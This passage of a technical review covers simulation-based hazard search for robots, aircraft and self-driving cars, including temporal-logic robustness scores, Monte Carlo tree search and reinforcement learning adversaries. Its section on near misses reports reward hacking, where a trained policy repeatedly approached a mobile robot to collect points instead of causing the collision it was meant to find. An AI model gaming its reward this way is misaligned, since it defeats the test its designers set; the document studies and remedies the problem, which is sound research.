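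A score based on distance is only a rough guide to the risk of collision, because coming close to a person more often does not always mean colliding more often. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a robot controller called Diffusion Policy spent more of the time within ten centimetres of a person than another controller, π₀ (9.5% against 8.8%), but collided with the person in fewer episodes (17.4% against 20.7%).

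### Deriving the score from the specification

The three-case metric is specific to people and robots, and someone had to design it. Signal temporal logic is more general. It is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" in addition to "and", "or" and "not". From any formula in this language, a program can calculate a robustness value for a run. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

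Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain this with a simulated car that must not go faster than 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness is the smallest margin during that time:

*ρ* = min (120 − speed(*t*)), for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 20

In one run, the driver presses the accelerator fully and then lets go. The car reaches 119.58 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is +0.42. In another run, the driver keeps the accelerator down, the car reaches 120.21, and the robustness is −0.21. A yes-or-no check would give the first run the same result as one in which the car never moved, but the robustness shows that the first run was a near miss.

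The robustness of a longer formula is calculated by fixed rules. "Always" becomes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. "And" becomes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If they are 520 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the margins are +20 and −10. Sufficient separation in either direction keeps the aircraft safe, so the robustness at that moment is the larger margin, 20.

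This has two advantages over a hand-made score. The score cannot become inconsistent with the specification, because it comes from the same formula. The language can also express requirements about timing, for example that a robot must stop within half a second after someone breaks a light curtain. Huck's specification applies to one state at a time, so it could express this requirement only if the state included a timer.

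The main weakness appears when a formula combines different quantities. The rule from the robot cells, for example, requires that at every moment either the distance is greater than zero or the contact force is within its limit. The robustness at each moment is the larger of *d* and *F*ₘₐₓ − *F*. If the limit is 140 newtons and nobody is touching the robot, the force is zero and the second value is 140, so the robustness is 140 whether the worker is five centimetres or five metres away. This gives the search no more information than a yes or no would. Dividing the force by its limit does not solve the problem, because the second value is then 1, which still exceeds every distance below one metre. The three-case metric avoids this by using only the distance before contact and only the force afterwards.

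*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that the success of a search can depend on the units of measurement. One remedy is to bring all quantities to a common scale, but this requires knowing their ranges in advance, and a careless choice creates new errors. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example with a car's speed and engine revolutions. The robustness was 45, but dividing it by 2,100, the upper end of a range wide enough for both quantities, reduced it to about 0.02. This looked like a near violation, although the speed was far from violating the requirement. The paper instead scales each value by the range of the part of the formula that produced it. Corso and colleagues describe another approach, which is to score each quantity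 separately and have an algorithm choose which one to pursue in each round. In the robot cell, the search could then try to reduce the distance in some rounds without the force affecting the score.

Robustness is also not smooth. A slight change in behaviour can shift the worst moment of the run to a different time step or a different part of the formula, which abruptly changes the slope of the score. This is a serious obstacle for methods that follow the slope, so researchers often replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) names it as the main difficulty in computing control commands that satisfy such formulas. The problem is less severe for hazard search, because a black-box simulator supplies no slopes. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that this kind of testing mostly uses algorithms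 that need only the scores. Those algorithms can still get stuck, because the score usually has many local optima.

Robustness, like the three-case metric, depends only on the worst moment of a run. A worker who passes close to the robot once gets the same score as one who stays there for ten seconds. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a score that takes the whole run into account. In a test with a simulated car, minimising this score led to more severe violations of the limits on speed and engine revolutions. Calculating it took 0.41 milliseconds instead of 0.34, a negligible difference compared with the time a simulation takes. But the worst moment is the natural thing to score when a search only needs to find one unsafe state. A score that adds up points over time can also lead to reward hacking, where the simulated worker collects points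 from repeated near misses and avoids the collision that would end the run.

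## Monte Carlo tree search over action sequences

Once engineers have a behaviour space and a score, they need an algorithm that uses the scores of earlier runs to choose the next behaviour. Most of the Karlsruhe experiments used Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a behaviour one action at a time, records how well each opening sequence of actions has scored, and uses more of the later runs to explore openings that scored well.

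The method comes from computer Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that researchers had no efficient formula for judging an unfinished game. The program therefore plays out many continuations and averages the results. An unfinished visit to a robot cell is similarly hard to judge. A worker who has taken three steps to the left of the sensor mat is in no danger yet, but the next few steps could lead to the gap beside the mat.

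### How the tree grows

The root of the tree is the initial state *s*₀. Each branch is an action, and each further node is the state the simulation reaches after the actions leading to it. The program doesn't need to store that state, because the simulated cell always reacts the same way to the same actions, so the list of actions is enough to recreate it. Huck gives this as one reason for choosing the method, because it makes the search usable on black boxes.

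Each simulation run has four stages:

1. Selection: starting from *s*₀, the program follows actions that are already in the tree.
2. Expansion: at some node, it tries an action that it has not tried there before, and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Rollout: it picks the remaining actions at random until the run ends.
4. Backpropagation: it uses the result of the run to update the record of every action it took inside the tree.

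In the mat cell, where a run has eight actions, the tree might contain a step to the left followed by a step forward. A new run could follow these two, add "step forward while bending to the right" as a third action, and choose the last five at random. If the run scores well, the search raises the recorded scores of the first three actions, and later runs become more likely to start in the same way.

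The record of an action *a* at a node *s* consists of two numbers. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the runs that took the action there, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is their average result. After a run with result *q*, the program raises the count by one and updates the average:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + (*q* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / *N*(*s*, *a*)

Three runs with results of 0.14, 0.61 and 1.8, for example, give an average of 0.85.

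Averaging the results of an action can hide a hazard. If one continuation ends in a serious collision and the next fifty are harmless, the average makes the action look poor. The best run may also occur during a random rollout, which the tree does not record. Lee and colleagues therefore store the best run of the whole search separately, and the Karlsruhe program writes every unsafe run to a log file.

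When the program has to choose among actions it has already tried, it takes the one with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × √( ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*) )

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions with few visits, and the constant *c* sets its size. Suppose a node has 16 visits and *c* is 1. Walking forward has averaged 0.5 over nine visits, which gives 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. Turning left has averaged only 0.3, but over two visits, which gives 0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48. The program turns left, because two runs are too few to dismiss an action.

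The 2021 paper by Huck and colleagues omits the logarithm from this formula. This is probably a misprint, because the logarithm appears in Huck's thesis and in the article by Lee and colleagues, whose algorithm the Karlsruhe group used. Without it, the bonus for turning left would be 2.83 instead of 1.18. More importantly, a poor action would keep a fixed share of the visits however long the search ran, whereas with the logarithm its share shrinks towards zero.

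### Limiting the number of branches

The basic algorithm tries every available action at a node before it repeats any. With 36 actions, this would use 36 runs on the first step, and trying every pair of actions would take 1,296. A search with 320 runs could look further ahead in only a few places.

Progressive widening avoids this by letting the number of branches grow slowly. At each visit, the program adds a new action only if the number of actions it has tried at this node is below

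*k* × *N*(*s*)ᵅ

Otherwise, it uses the selection formula to choose an earlier action to repeat. With *k* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the limit is the square root of the number of visits. The program adds a new action on visits 1, 2, 5, 10 and 17, and repeats earlier ones in between. After 100 visits, it has tried about 10 of the 36 actions.

With these settings, the search would have tried about 18 first actions after 320 runs. If the runs were shared equally, each first action would have about 18 visits and five follow-up actions, and each follow-up would have three or four visits. The tree would end soon after that, so the search would guide about the first three or four of the eight actions and choose the rest at random. In practice, the search visits high-scoring branches much more often, so the tree grows deeper there. Larger values of *k* or *α* make the tree broader and shallower.

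### Adaptive stress testing of a collision avoidance system

The Karlsruhe group took this use of tree search from adaptive stress testing. Lee and colleagues describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions made in sequence. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In adaptive stress testing, the states are those of the simulator, the actions are disturbances, and the discount factor is 1, so all rewards count in full.

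The search receives one of three rewards at each step:

- a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −*d*, if the run ends without a failure, where *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to one
- ln *p*(*x* | *s*) at every other step, the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*

The miss distance lets the search compare runs that ended safely, and the logarithms steer it towards likely failures. Two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 add ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 to the total, which equals ln 0.1, or about −2.3. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is also the most likely one. The bonus for finding a failure must be large enough, because otherwise an ordinary flight could score higher than one that ends in failure.

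At each step, the search chooses a seed for the random number generator instead of setting the disturbance directly. The simulator then draws a disturbance according to its probability, so a rollout with random seeds looks like ordinary traffic. Neighbouring seeds are unrelated and their number is practically unlimited, so without progressive widening the program would hardly ever use the same seed twice and could not build up averages. In the robot cells, each seed corresponds to one of the worker's actions.

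Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the existing system. These systems track nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tell the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

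Each search started from one encounter between two aircraft that the group drew from a statistical model of US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew until the system gave an instruction. The simulated pilots obeyed instructions perfectly after a delay of five seconds for the first and three for later ones, and carried on as before during the delay. The search kept controlling their turns and speed throughout. Each search had 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps, with *k* = 0.5, *α* = 0.85 and *c* = 100. The large *c* suits this study because total rewards were typically below −1,000, so a bonus of 1 or 2 would have made no difference.

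The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per search, it found near collisions in 25 of 100. These numbers are not accident rates, because the group chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the pilots towards it. As Lee and colleagues point out, the results don't show that the other encounters were safe either.

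Many of the failures required manoeuvres that pilots rarely make, such as a sudden climb towards an aircraft about to pass overhead. A more useful finding came from some encounters with three aircraft, in which the system told all three to follow the same vertical speed, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received contradictory messages from the other two. According to the simulator's model of pilot behaviour, one such encounter was billions of times more likely than another three-aircraft failure that the group describes. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but the result suggests that the search can find real design flaws.

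The group also compared tree search with random sampling, giving both the same computing time because tree search needs extra calculations between runs. Tree search found more near collisions as the computing time increased. Random sampling found none, even with the longest time allowed, roughly 40 minutes.

In a further experiment, the search ran two simulations side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and was rewarded for finding cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS stayed safe. It covered 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best runs from each, and found 28 near collisions from 10 encounters. With the roles reversed, it found 39 from 22 encounters. The direction of this difference agrees with ordinary simulation studies, in which ACAS X was safer. ACAS X warns later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, and in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents, the later warning left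 too little time. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

### Robot cells with seeded flaws

Huck and colleagues first applied the method to a robot cell in 2020, using software Lee's group had published. They removed the probability term from the reward to find hazards regardless of how likely they were. They planted three flaws in the model, one at a time: a laser scanner zone that was too narrow, a robot elbow that stuck out into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence. The search had 200 runs, and any contact with a moving robot counted as unsafe.

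Tree search found the flaw in 28 of 30 test runs, while random sampling found it in 14. For each flaw, tree search also needed fewer than half as many simulations as random sampling on average. A variant that chose the most promising action after a number of simulations and continued from there found the flaw in 29 test runs. The group placed the worker at a sensible starting point for each flaw, which made the task easier for all three methods.

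The larger 2021 experiment covered six workplaces, including the cells with the mat and the light curtain. Huck and colleagues ran each method ten times per workplace, with up to 320 simulations of eight actions each. The table shows the mean number of simulations each method needed to find the hazard, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Seeded flaw | Tree search | Random sampling | Ratio of means | Test runs that missed it (tree / random) |
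|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening in a barrier is too close to the robot's path | 16.3 (12.8) | 37.4 (52.8) | 2.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Sensor mat does not cover the sides | 131.6 (76.6) | 203.4 (133.4) | 1.5 | 1 / 4 |
| Reduced speed is safe for the arms but not for the head | 83.1 (45.8) | 115.8 (113.0) | 1.4 | 0 / 1 |
| Robot stops too late behind a light curtain | 14.9 (13.4) | 28.5 (23.4) | 1.9 | 0 / 0 |
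| Worker enters one robot's scanner zone and reaches the other robot | 69.4 (66.8) | 174.3 (137.7) | 2.5 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 (25.6) | 71.1 (57.9) | 2.9 | 0 / 0 |

Tree search missed the hazard in 1 of 60 test runs, and random sampling missed it in 7. Huck's thesis reports the same experiment and adds that a miss counted as 320 simulations, so the averages for random sampling would have been higher with a larger budget. The thesis gives the tree search average for the feed opening as 12.8. This looks like a copying error, because 12.8 is the standard deviation in the 2021 paper.

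The paper calls the differences significant in all six workplaces, but most of them are uncertain, given ten test runs each and such large spreads. The difference between the averages is more than twice its standard error only for the last two workplaces in the table. The misses are not conclusive on their own either, because eight misses would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time if both methods were equally reliable. Taken together, the results make a stronger case for tree search, which was faster in all six workplaces and had a much clearer lead in 2020.

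The advantage is also modest compared with the aircraft study, where random sampling found nothing. All six flaws here were fairly easy to find by chance, so a guided search had little room to improve on random sampling.

### The missed hazard in the mat cell

The one miss came from the harmless collisions on one side of the mat cell. When the group repeated the test run with the same random seed, the worker walked around the mat on the right, where only the slow part of the arm is within reach, instead of on the left, which was the dangerous side.

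A tree search can get stuck like this because early successes determine which actions it tries in later runs. After a few runs had produced collisions on the right, the first steps in that direction had high average scores. Runs to the left also had to get around the mat and reach past the fence at the correct moment, and most probably ended without contact. The bonus for rarely tried actions would eventually have sent more runs to the left, but the search stopped after 320 runs.

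The reward may have made this worse. The 2021 version gave a fixed bonus for an unsafe state and otherwise deducted 1 divided by the danger level. When the worker is far from the robot, the danger level is 0.01 and the deduction is 100 points. For a collision at 80% of the force limit, the deduction is 1.25. Moving from the first situation to the second gains almost 99 points, but going from 80% to just under the limit gains only another quarter of a point. The search is therefore rewarded heavily for finding some collision, but very little for finding a harder one until it happens to exceed the limit and receives the bonus.

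### Tree search with a model of the workflow

In the six workplaces, the worker could perform any action at any time. For longer workflows, Huck combined tree search with a state machine, or automaton, that rules out impossible sequences, and called the result automata-constrained search. The automaton changes state whenever the simulated worker acts, and the search can then choose only from the actions the automaton allows next. In the cell with the control panel and the override button, for example, a worker who has just picked up a part must draw back the hand before doing anything else, so that node of the search tree has one branch instead of ten.

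The search draws the parameters, such as walking speed, at random at the start of each run and keeps them fixed until the end. Two runs with the same actions can therefore reach different states, and the average at a node includes runs with both fast and slow workers. If an action is dangerous only for a fast worker, the runs with slow workers lower its average.

Huck tested this version in three cells, with ten test runs of 500 simulations per method. The first was the cell with the control panel. The second was modelled on a workplace in a German car factory, where a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox. The robot could crush the worker's hand between a gearwheel and the housing, or hit the worker's head with its elbow. The third cell added a light curtain to the second, which stopped the robot, but too slowly. Sequences were up to 12 actions long in the first cell and 10 in the others.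 The random baseline also used only possible sequences, so any difference between the methods came from the guidance.

This time Huck counted how many different unsafe sequences each method found. Tree search found more than random sampling in the cell with the control panel and in the gearbox cell with the light curtain, but fewer in the gearbox cell without the curtain. Huck's explanation is that unsafe sequences were common there, so random sampling came across many of them, whereas tree search kept returning to the ones it had already found. The unsafe sequences from tree search had higher average risk scores, though, probably because it repeated them with different speeds and positions until it found worse collisions.

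To check this explanation, Huck varied the response time of the light curtain. With an infinite response time, the curtain never stops the robot, and random sampling did better than tree search. As the response became faster and collisions rarer, tree search caught up and then increasingly outperformed random sampling. Since only the response time changed, this is better evidence than a comparison between different cells. It suggests engineers should begin with random search, which needs little computation, and use tree search if that finds few hazards.

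### Where the method fits

Tree search works best when a behaviour consists of a small number of distinct actions. A continuous quantity such as a steering angle has infinitely many values, so the search has to divide it into steps or use progressive widening to return to values it has already tried. Huck instead used reinforcement learning with a neural network for a mobile robot and a worker whose speed and direction could vary continuously.

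Short runs help too, because each simulation adds at most one node to the tree. The aircraft study managed longer runs, but 2,000 nodes cannot cover much of a 50-step flight. If the search had divided its visits equally, it would have guided only the first few seconds. Most of each flight was a rollout, and using a realistic model of how pilots fly helped, since a simulated factory worker picking actions at random for 50 steps would mostly wander about.

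The simulator must also be able to return to an earlier situation. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) calls saving and restoring states a prerequisite for tree-based search, but it isn't strictly necessary. Lee's group instead reset the simulator and replayed the same actions or seeds from the beginning, which takes longer and works only if the simulator reacts the same way every time.

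Li and colleagues used the method on simulated traffic in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. The search controlled the steering and acceleration of one vehicle, while the others reacted according to a standard model of human driving. The score reflected collisions as well as how comfortable and natural the driving was. In the deeper and well-explored parts of the tree, the program could subtract the bonus for rarely tried actions instead of adding it, which favours actions that have reliably scored well over those that did so once or twice.

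The search caused a collision in 85% of its attempts when the score included the extra requirements, compared with 75.6% when it covered only collisions. With the extra requirements, the vehicle mostly braked hard, which the group considers closer to how real accidents happen, whereas without them it used all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres about equally often. The other vehicles followed a standard driver model, so the result is evidence about the search method more than about the safety of any particular self-driving car.

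Other researchers have used tree search to explore changes to a text, rather than the movements of a person or vehicle in a simulated world. *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it to generate test cases for database software. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), each node is a test question for a language model. The program keeps one tree for exploring new topics and another for exploring questions similar to those the model has already answered wrongly, and it prefers nodes whose follow-up questions often cause failures. Li and colleagues mention work that combines adaptive stress testing with tree search to find changes in wording that make language models fail at planning tasks.

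## Reinforcement learning of hazardous behaviour

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current state of the simulation, whereas tree search produces a list of actions that leads to an unsafe state. The survey by Corso and colleagues also uses the policy to distinguish reinforcement learning from optimisation methods, which look for one particular sequence of actions.

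Suppose a search has found that a worker who takes three steps to the left and two forward collides with the robot's arm. If the robot starts half a second late, a worker who repeats those five steps arrives too early, and there is no collision. A policy could make the simulated worker wait until the arm swings outwards before stepping forward, which would cause a collision regardless of when the robot starts.

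The policy is usually a neural network that receives numbers such as positions and speeds and computes the next action. The network treats similar situations alike, so what it learns three seconds into one run can also help twenty seconds into another. A search tree, by contrast, rarely guides more than the first few actions of a long run. The network can also output a continuous quantity, such as a walking speed of 1.23 metres per second, without the range being divided into steps.

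The main disadvantage of reinforcement learning is the number of simulations it uses. Huck's group allowed tree search 320 runs in the mat cell, and reinforcement learning 20,000 for the mobile robot described below. The policy also has to receive the state at every step, including the robot's position, whereas tree search can work from a list of earlier actions. The simulator therefore can't be a black box, although the robot's controller still can.

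### Training with proximal policy optimisation

The Karlsruhe group trained its policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular general-purpose algorithm. In each state, the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, for example walking speeds around 1 metre per second and mostly between 0.7 and 1.3. The program draws the next action from this distribution, so the simulated worker does something slightly different in each run. Training repeats four steps:

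1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current policy, and record every state, action and reward.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward followed it than usually follows from that state.
3. Adjust the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. Start again with the adjusted policy.

Suppose runs from a certain spot beside the robot earn 40 points on average, and a run in which the worker turned left there earned 60. Turning left then has an estimated advantage of 20. But that run may just have been lucky, and a large adjustment could ruin a policy that was working well. PPO therefore limits how far each batch can change the policy. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, used it to train a simulated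 car that tests other cars. For each recorded action, the algorithm computes

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* )

and adjusts the network to make the average of these values as large as possible. *A* is the advantage, and *r* is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function moves any *r* outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε* to the nearest limit.

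If *ε* is 0.2 and the worker previously turned left 10% of the time, raising this to 12% increases the value from 20 to 24. Raising it to 15% still gives 24, so going beyond 12% has no further benefit in this batch. If turning left keeps scoring well, later batches can raise the probability again.

### A mobile robot and a simulated worker

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used PPO to test a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. They connected a real controller's code to the simulator. The controller uses ceiling cameras to locate the worker and the robot, predicts the worker's path and steers the robot around it. As a backup, a laser scanner stops the robot when something enters the area around it.

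At each step, the policy chose the worker's walking speed, up to 1.5 metres per second, and turning rate, up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. The group counted a collision as unsafe unless the robot was standing still or the worker ran into it from behind. The worker and the robot started at right angles to each other, face to face, or with the robot behind the worker. The scanner had a range of 1.25 or 2 metres, or was absent.

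While the robot was moving, near misses scored e^(−*d*), as in the three-case metric, and collisions scored between 100 and 200, depending on how fast both were going. The group tested two rewards based on these scores. The accumulated reward gave the score at every time step, so the scores added up over the run. The maximum reward was zero until the end of the run, when it gave the highest score from the run.

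The comparison method chose speeds and turning rates at random. Its worker kept walking into walls at first, so the group added a rule to make it avoid obstacles. Each method had three test runs, with different random seeds, for each of the nine combinations of start and scanner. A test run had up to 20,000 action sequences, each ending when the robot reached its goal, a collision occurred or 30 seconds had passed.

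The maximum-reward version found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the accumulated-reward version did so in 19. The paper gets 27 by multiplying three starts, three scanner settings and three algorithms, but the algorithms shouldn't be a factor in that count because each comparison is between two of them. The 27 comparisons are probably the nine combinations of start and scanner setting, with three seeds each. If so, and if the methods were equally good, 19 or more wins would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and 24 or more almost never.

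In one of the collisions, the policy had learned to exploit a gap between the areas the laser scanner monitored. This is the kind of design flaw the method is meant to find. However, random sampling also found collisions in all nine combinations. Reinforcement learning mostly produced more collisions but hardly any more types of collision.

### Near misses that pay better than a collision

With the accumulated reward, the policy often learned to collect reward without colliding at all, a clear case of reward hacking. The worker walked in front of the robot and came close enough to collect points, until the laser scanner stopped the robot. The worker then stepped out of the scanner's range, the robot started again, and the worker walked back in front of it. This continued until the 30 seconds were over.

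Staying close to the moving robot can earn more points than causing a collision. A collision earns at most 200 points and ends the run, while staying close earns up to 1 point per time step. At 20 steps per second, for example, a full run has 600 steps, so an average of 0.4 points per step adds up to 240. A policy also earns points for being close in almost every run, whereas it may rarely cause a collision at the start of training.

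In some test runs, this behaviour stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for a long time without a collision, but this only reduced the problem. With the maximum reward, they saw no reward hacking. A second near miss adds nothing to this reward, so the policy can increase it only by making the most dangerous moment worse.

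The change also reduced computing time. Test runs took between 42 and 78 hours on average with the accumulated reward, and between 20 and 53 hours with the maximum reward. The average reduction was about 45% when the robot had a scanner and 26% when it had none, which fits the explanation, since the trick depends on the scanner. A possible drawback of the maximum reward is that the policy gets no feedback until a run ends, which makes it necessary to identify which of many actions earned the points, but in this study the benefit was clearly greater.

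Huck and colleagues suggest considering the maximum reward for other safety tests, although they tested only one robot. They propose studying systematically which testing problems are prone to reward hacking and which rewards suit those problems. They also want to reward the policy for collisions that differ from earlier ones.

A reward for closeness also worked poorly in some tests of a self-driving car. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a policy to control the vehicle ahead of the car and cause a collision. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the distance between the two, and a collision earned a million points. On a straight road and on a route with a right turn, the policy caused about twice as many collisions in four hours as random actions did. On a route with a left turn, it caused fewer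 than random actions did. There, the policy had learned to bring the vehicles closer together, but in a way that seldom led to a collision. Random actions mostly sent the lead vehicle straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it blocked the lane and the self-driving car hit it.

Giamattei and colleagues also repeated a 2023 experiment in which Haq and colleagues had found reinforcement learning better than random testing. They found that the random tests had used a setting that ignored the simulator's collision sensors and therefore missed many collisions. When both methods used the sensors, the difference disappeared. The earlier experiment used Q-learning, which in its basic form keeps a table with a row for each state. Each state consisted of 19 values, most of them continuous, so the same state hardly ever occurred twice and the program could learn very little. A neural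 network avoids this problem because it can treat similar states alike.

### Tree search and reinforcement learning at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* compares reinforcement learning with tree search on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Both methods controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. As in the aircraft study, the reward penalised unlikely actions, so a total closer to zero means a more likely collision. The reinforcement learning policy was a neural network trained with a predecessor of PPO.

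| Situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search (without sensor errors) | Reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 (−71) | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 (−15) | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 (−104) | −52 |

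Reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search did in all three situations. One reason is that tree search chose a single random seed at each step, which determined both the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors. Tree search therefore couldn't keep a good movement without the unnecessary errors that came with it, whereas the network could set each quantity separately. The network's collisions were still more likely when the researchers recalculated the tree search rewards without sensor errors, as the numbers in brackets show.

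The claim about efficiency is less secure. The paper states that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but it multiplies the average for tree search by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for a reliable result. Without this factor, as in the table above, reinforcement learning needed about a sixth as many steps as tree search in the first situation and a sixteenth in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. Even with the factor, it needed 43% as many steps in the second situation, far more than the stated 1%. The tree search figures also count only the steps until it found a collision.

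The second situation was easy for tree search because the pedestrian only had to keep walking. It was also the only one that revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In the other two situations, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the paper blames the pedestrian. A designer could fix the fault by making the car respond to pedestrians before they step into the road, but would learn little from the other collisions.

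### Carrying failures from a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Running a million steps is feasible in a simple simulator, but not in one that renders camera images and runs the complete driving software. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for a collision in a simple simulator first and then looked for a similar one in the detailed simulator.

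The policy learns to cause a collision through the backward algorithm, which other researchers had developed to learn a difficult video game from one recorded example. Here the example is the collision from the less detailed simulator. Training in the detailed simulator starts ten steps before the end of this recording, where the pedestrian is already close to the car and the policy has little left to learn. Once the policy causes a collision from there, the starting point moves back four steps, and this repeats until the policy can cause one from the beginning. The policy doesn't have to copy the recording, so it can adapt to differences between the simulators.

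Some collisions happen only because the fast simulator is inaccurate. The program rejects a recording if the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision. Rejecting a recording often takes little computing time because the first training runs are short.

The group tested the method on another pedestrian crossing, using pairs of simulators that differed in one respect. The table shows the number of steps in the more detailed simulator before the first collision, with that number as a percentage of the direct search's steps in brackets.

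| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new policy | Backward algorithm, policy from the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) |
| No laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | not possible |

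The method also needed 25,600 to 112,000 steps in the faster simulator. Across both simulators, training a new policy took more steps than the direct search in the first three comparisons. The method therefore saves time only when a step in the faster simulator takes much less time than a step in the other.

This was probably the case in a final test with DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from Nvidia. After about 265,000 steps in a simpler simulator, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps in DriveSim, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The car still used the same simple driving rule, so the test shows that the method runs on an industrial simulator, but not that it finds faults in industrial driving software.

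Continuing with the policy from the simpler simulator was faster than starting with a new one whenever it worked, but in other trials it found no collision where a new policy did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying it first and starting again with a new policy if it fails. They also warn that the method can miss failures that have no counterpart in the simpler simulator. For example, a flaw in camera software would not show up in a simulator without cameras.

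### Learned traffic and its realism

More recent studies train several road users at once. *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) trained three cars to surround a self-driving car. Once one of them is close enough, it switches to a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as changing into the self-driving car's lane and braking. In tests on seven road layouts, with 200 runs per method, between 9% and 15% of runs ended in a safety violation, compared with 5% to 11% when the three cars learned separately, 0.2% to 7% when a genetic algorithm planned each car's actions in advance, and 0.1% to 5% when the cars acted at random.

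The difference between the separately trained cars and the genetic algorithm suggests that reacting to the other car during the run helps. But the comparison gives the learned policies an advantage, because the 200 runs don't include their training, which took about 15 minutes in a simplified simulator. The genetic algorithm also seems to have received points only when a violation occurred, so nothing guided its search before the first one. The full method's lead over the separately trained cars may come partly from the fixed manoeuvres.

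*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) began with a model that had learned from recorded traffic to predict how vehicles move, and trained it further so that one or two vehicles in each scene would obstruct the car under test. All seven driving programs tested scored worse against this traffic, and their average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46. The cars mainly made less progress and came closer to collisions. Their scores for avoiding collisions changed little, and two of the seven improved. The method is therefore a useful test of how well a program copes with difficult traffic, but these results are weak evidence that it can find hazards. More aggressive search methods disrupted the cars more but made the traffic less realistic.

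Training against these obstructive vehicles also improved one of the driving programs. Its score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 on a set of hard scenes and from 34.89 to 40.70 on a set of rare ones. The obstructive vehicles lowered its score by 3.14 points after the training, compared with 4.15 before.

Guo and colleagues make the aggressiveness adjustable. Their test car receives a number *α* between 0 and *π*/2, and its reward combines two main parts:

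sin(*α*) × (reward for obstructing the other car) + cos(*α*) × (reward for driving efficiently)

At *α* = 0, the test car is rewarded only for driving efficiently, and at *α* = *π*/2 only for obstructing the other car, though even then it loses points for breaking driving norms. A tester can raise *α* gradually from a small value to find how much interference the other car can take before it makes mistakes.

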